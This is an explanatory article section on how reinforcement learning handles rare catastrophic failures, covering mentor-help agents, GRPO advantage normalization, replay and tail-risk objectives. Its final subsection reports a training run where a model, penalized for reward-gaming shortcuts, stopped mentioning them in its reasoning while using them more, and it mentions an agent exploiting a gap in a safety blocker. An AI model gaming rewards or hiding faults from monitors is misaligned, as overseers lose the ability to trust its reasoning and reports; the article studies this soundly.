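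### Can an agent learn when to ask for help?

A person who has to watch every step is expensive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that decides for itself when to ask a mentor what to do. The goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the agent's overall chance over T steps is

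μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions. To apply those actions in other states, it relies on local generalization, the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a similar state adds risk of at most a constant c times the distance between the two states.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the situations an agent can face into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about one section by asking for help in another. With 10,000 sections and c = 1, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. But an agent that has asked about only a few sections guesses wrong about half the time. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million, whereas the mentor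 would never cause one. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated. The 2025 version of the algorithm works like this:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action in the current state.
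2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If this state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks for help, follows the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions.

When the prediction is wrong, the agent still takes an action that was right for the mentor in a state within distance ε of the current one, so the mistake adds at most c × ε to the risk. As tasks get longer, the designer reduces ε faster than the number of mistakes grows, so the total added risk approaches zero.

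In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their guarantee covers environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. The agent is compared with the mentor acting on its own from the same starting state, so acting well after entering Hell does not count in the agent's favor.

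The guarantee is weak for complicated machines. If n numbers describe a state, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the added risk and the share of steps with questions both shrink in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

With n = 1, the bound is 0.03 after a million steps. Describing a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation takes 12 numbers, so n = 12 and the bound is still 0.59 after a million steps. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 10⁵² steps. This is the worst case, and a drone might do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

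The agent is also limited by its mentor. If the mentor always takes the long route, the agent will too, even when L = 2,000 and the shortcut is better. And if the drone's sensors don't detect power lines, a field with a power line will look familiar after a flight over a field without one, so the drone won't ask the mentor for help.

### What happens to the training data?

When a person or safeguard prevents a failure, nobody observes what would have happened. The training data then contain even fewer failures, so the agent can forget the danger more easily, and removing the protection later becomes riskier.

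Some methods don't record the actions they prevent. The buffer of the agent with the conservative critic contains only the actions it carried out. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues store transitions from both of their policies, but not the action that the safety policy replaced.

Recording blocked attempts can help, depending on what the record contains. Suppose a filter stops every shortcut flight and sends the drone along the long route, which is worth 5:

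| Record after a block | What the drone learns about the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The long route and its reward | Nothing, so the old estimate can drift |
| The shortcut and the long route's reward | It is worth 5 |
| The shortcut and a penalty of 100 | It is worth −100 |

The option in the middle row is a serious mistake because it makes a dangerous action look as good as its safe replacement. Saunders and colleagues used the penalty, which gives the drone a negative example every time it attempts the shortcut, whereas real flights would produce one crash in 500 trips. If the drone forgets and tries the shortcut again, the filter stops it and the penalty corrects the estimate without a crash.

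But attempts also become rare as the agent improves, as the rise in ρ from 166 to 100,000 shows. Blocked attempts will eventually disappear from an ordinary buffer, just as crashes do, so they need a reserved store too.

A more basic limitation is that a blocked attempt records only the filter's judgment, since the drone never flies the route. If the filter is wrong, the drone will learn to avoid a safe route, as in the hot stove effect, but without ever having had a bad flight there. The penalty also replaces a small chance of a crash with a certain loss. With L = 2,000, the shortcut is worth 6, but the drone learns a value of −100 however many times it tries. The designer could instead record 10 − q × L, where q is the estimated crash rate, but that value would be only as accurate as q.

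Training the filter on its own decisions adds no new evidence either. The filter will become more reliable at blocking what it already blocks, but a hazard it doesn't recognize will still appear in the data only as a crash. New evidence has to come from outside the filter, such as from a person who reviews a sample of blocked attempts or a simulator that continues each attempt from the moment it was blocked. If a thousand simulated continuations of a blocked flight all end safely, the operator has a reason to inspect the filter, but not enough evidence to fly the route.

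## Do the same effects appear when language models are trained by reinforcement?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, usually after first training them to predict text. The model is the policy, the prompt is the state and a complete answer is the action, so one answer corresponds to one of the drone's trips. A failure might be an answer that helps someone build a weapon or, for a model that operates a computer, a command that deletes a customer's data.

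Most of the published experiments reward correct answers to mathematics problems, where failures are common and harmless. They show how the training methods treat good and bad answers, but several of the conclusions below about rare, severe failures rest only on the formulas.

### Scoring answers in groups

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares several answers to the same prompt:

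1. The model writes G answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward R. In other versions, a second model that has learned human preferences does this.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (R − μ) / σ.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

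If all G answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When each answer is right with probability p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, with eight answers per group.

When failures are rare, a much higher share of groups contain only answers with the same score. If an answer fails with probability 0.001 and all other answers score the same, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a failure. A group would need 2,995 answers to have a 95% chance of containing one. This is the same sampling problem as in the drone example, and it follows from the same equation.

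### How the division removes the size of the penalty

Suppose seven answers receive a reward r and the eighth fails and receives r − L. The mean is r − L/8, so the failure lies 7L/8 below it and each other answer L/8 above it. The standard deviation is

σ = √[((7L/8)² + 7 × (L/8)²) / 8] = √7 × L/8

Dividing by it gives

A(failure) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

A(other) = 1/√7 ≈ 0.38

L cancels out, so a minor fault and a catastrophe produce the same update. With only two answers per group, the advantages are always 1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference between the two rewards then affects the update.

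GRPO uses a different divisor for each group, so a penalty in one group is no longer comparable with the rewards in another. Normalizing by one fixed number would not have this effect.

A lone failure in a group of eight answers has the same effect as a penalty of 8/√7, or about 3, would have without division by the group's standard deviation. The division therefore triples the influence of a penalty of 1 and reduces that of a penalty of 10,000 by a factor of about 3,300. In a group of G answers, a lone failure has an advantage of −√(G − 1) whatever the penalty, so its magnitude grows slowly with group size. With 64 answers, the advantage is about −7.9.

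When the other seven answers differ in quality, a huge penalty also drowns out those differences. Suppose four answers are correct and score 1, three are wrong but harmless and score 0, and one is harmful:

| Reward for the harmful answer | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong but harmless | Advantage, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −2.62 |
| −1,000 | 0.379 | 0.376 | −2.65 |

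With a penalty of 1,000, the model learns almost nothing from this group about which answers are correct, and the update makes the wrong answers more likely as well as the correct ones.

Suppose the drone trains with GRPO and flies each route four times per group. In a group without a crash, each shortcut trip has an advantage of 1 and each long trip −1, for a shortcut total of 4. If one shortcut trip crashes, that total falls to 3 × 0.38 − 2.65, or about −1.5. Only 0.8% of such groups contain a crash, so the drone learns to take the shortcut whether L is 2,000 or 10,000. With groups split evenly between the routes, it would learn to prefer the long route only if at least about a quarter of shortcut trips ended in a crash.

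### Variants without the division

Two variants, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") and leave-one-out REINFORCE, only subtract a mean. Bay and Yearick show that the two variants' advantages differ only by a constant factor. The failure in the first example then has an advantage proportional to L, and the updates are right on average, so a drone with L = 10,000 would learn to avoid the shortcut. But the earlier difficulty returns, because more than 99% of groups do not include the penalty and the rest produce enormous updates. Developers also often cap the length of each update's gradient, which can again remove much of the penalty's size. *DyJR* (2026), which studies replay for language models, capped it at 1.0.

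A third variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups whose answers all score the same and samples more to replace them. If failures are the only source of differences, every remaining group contains a failure. At a failure rate of 0.001, finding each group takes about 1,000 answers. DAPO gives rare failures more influence on training, but it doesn't restore L.

Experiments confirm that the division changes what models learn. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), the result closest to the drone's problem, models had to predict partly random outcomes. They became overconfident when trained with the division and were well calibrated without it. A model with this overconfidence would treat a one-in-500 crash as practically impossible.

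Another problem is that when the rewards in a group barely differ, σ is small, and dividing by it magnifies any differences, including those caused by noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when a learned model gave noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

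Removing it can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately | 32.8% | 81% |

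Separate normalization would also keep a rare penalty from obscuring the difference between correct and wrong answers. The penalty's size, L, would still cancel unless the designer multiplied the penalty by a weight after normalizing it. The formula implies this loss of size, but none of these experiments tested it, because none involved a rare catastrophe.

### Should bad answers count more or less than good ones?

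In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two kinds of feedback separately. They trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt. One version learned only from correct answers, by making them more likely, and another learned only from wrong answers, by making them less likely. They then measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct.

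Training only on wrong answers made the model more likely to solve a problem within k attempts for almost every k up to 256, and often matched GRPO. After this training, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. Training only on correct answers improved the larger model's first attempts, but with more than eight attempts it did worse than before training because its answers had become too similar.

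Zhu and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of a wrong answer spreads the lost probability over the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities. This works well if the model's next most likely answer is sensible. By the same logic, if the most likely alternatives to a harmful answer are also harmful, penalizing that answer would mostly make those alternatives more likely.

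These wrong answers were plentiful, and the model being trained had just written them. Failures seem to be less useful when they come from an older version of the model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied training on an older version's answers in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They weight each answer by its advantage, R − V, where R is the reward and V is a baseline the designer chooses. If failures earn 0 and successes earn 1, the model learns only from successes when V = 0 and only from failures when V = 1.

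The choice of the baseline V makes no difference on average when the current model generated the answers, but it matters a great deal when an older version did. Arnal and colleagues proved, for a policy stored as a table, that training never lowers the average reward if V is below the older policy's average reward. Once V reaches that average, the policy generally collapses onto a single answer, which may not be the best one. They recommend a low baseline because the current model may no longer make the older model's mistakes and so has less to learn from them.

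That reasoning suits mathematics, but for safety, a mistake the model no longer makes is the kind that Lipton and colleagues' agents forgot. A low baseline would matter little if the reward included the full penalty for failure, since lowering V from 0.5 to 0 would only change the advantage from −1,000.5 to −1,000. But if the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, V = 0 removes harmful answers from training altogether.

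*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested the method separately on stale data. The method averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but it scored higher than GRPO on only four of them. It scored 79.2 to GRPO's 70.2 on one benchmark and 14.2 to GRPO's 18.5 on another.

The reason for the gain is also uncertain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that rewards the model for imitating its older version, so the benefit may come from staying close to that version rather than from giving failures less weight. Still, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also attributes the problem to bad answers in old data. In its tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, plain REINFORCE performed substantially worse as the data became more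 outdated.

Language models also learn more from some wrong answers than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses are much more instructive than random errors, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Replaying old answers

GRPO normally uses each answer for one update and then discards it. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store individual answers and replay those with the largest advantages, positive or negative, alongside fresh ones. This did better than GRPO and simpler forms of replay in tests with three model sizes and five mathematics benchmarks. Simple replay can destabilize training because a language model changes quickly and stored answers become outdated.

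So prioritized replay can help language models, at least in mathematics. But if the priorities come from normalized advantages, it wouldn't rank catastrophes above ordinary mistakes. A harmful answer grouped with seven good ones would have a priority of 2.65, the same as an arithmetic mistake grouped with seven correct answers.

Another method, *ExGRPO* (2025), is designed to replay the most valuable past answers. In the settings that *DyJR* lists for it, replayed answers make up half of each minibatch, and replay begins once the model's success rate in a batch reaches 35%. The algorithm removes a prompt from replay when all of that prompt's answers are correct.

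Retiring solved problems saves effort in mathematics. But a prompt that leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would look solved in 99.2% of groups of eight, so the algorithm would probably retire the prompt before it produced a failure. The buffer would then lose its rare failures, much as the drone's does. Whether a language model would relapse as a result is an open question, because these experiments measured accuracy, not whether a model returned to a failure it had learned to avoid.

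### Training against the worst answers

Several methods apply tail-risk objectives such as CVaR to language models. The version that *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes takes the worst fraction α of answers to each prompt and averages the result over all prompts:

maximize the average over prompts x of CVaR(reward of answers to x)

How much this helps depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. With α = 0.05, if every prompt leads to a harmful answer with probability 0.001, the objective weights each failure 20 times as heavily as an ordinary average does. But if one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a harmful answer, that prompt gets no extra weight, because the objective averages over prompts in the usual way. Also, with eight answers per prompt, the worst 5% is less than half an answer, so the estimate would depend on a single answer.

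*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes sampling low-reward answers more often, to avoid the waste of data in CVaR training and give the model more updates from rare failures. Sampling failures is safer with language models than with drones, because harmful text does no damage in training as long as nobody acts on it, but this advantage doesn't extend to models with access to real computer systems.

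*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. For any level of harm, the new model should exceed that level no more often than a reference model does. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way were more robust to safety violations than models trained with a limit on average cost, and about as helpful. This is evidence that controlling the tail can reduce harmful output. However, if the reference model produces a catastrophe once in 1,000 answers, the constraint allows the new model to do so equally often. If the distributions are estimated from small batches, those batches will usually contain no such answer from either model.

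### Forecasting failures that a small test misses

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a test too small to find any examples of a behavior cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

With a language model, unlike a drone, a tester can sometimes calculate how likely a harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which builds on work that includes Uesato and colleagues' search for driving failures, estimates how likely each test prompt is to elicit the behavior. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across a much larger set of prompts. For example, if the riskiest of 1,000 prompts elicits a harmful answer once in a million attempts, the test will probably produce no harmful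 answer. But the spread of the highest probabilities can indicate how much riskier the worst of a million prompts might be. The forecast assumes that this pattern continues in the larger set and that users will send prompts like those in the test.

Developers need examples of a failure as well as a forecast of how often it will occur. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of building a sampler that produces realistic examples of a rare behavior. It measures how many model runs the sampler takes to build, how often it produces the behavior, how realistic and varied its examples are, and what resources each example requires. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of running the original model until it shows the behavior often enough, then fine-tuning it on those examples. Collecting 100 examples this way takes about 100,000 answers if the behavior occurs once in 1,000 answers,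 and is infeasible if it occurs once in a billion.

### A penalty that hid the failures

A penalty can also teach a model to stop revealing a failure. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer.

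Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It was a small run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

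In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though the solutions showed that it was getting worse.

The run shows that a model can learn to avoid the evidence of a fault instead of the fault itself, much as the Road Runner agent found a gap in its Blocker. It does not show that penalties hide rare, severe failures, because these shortcuts were common and were not catastrophes. If the failure were rare, the developer would have far fewer solutions in which to notice that the model had learned to avoid only the evidence.
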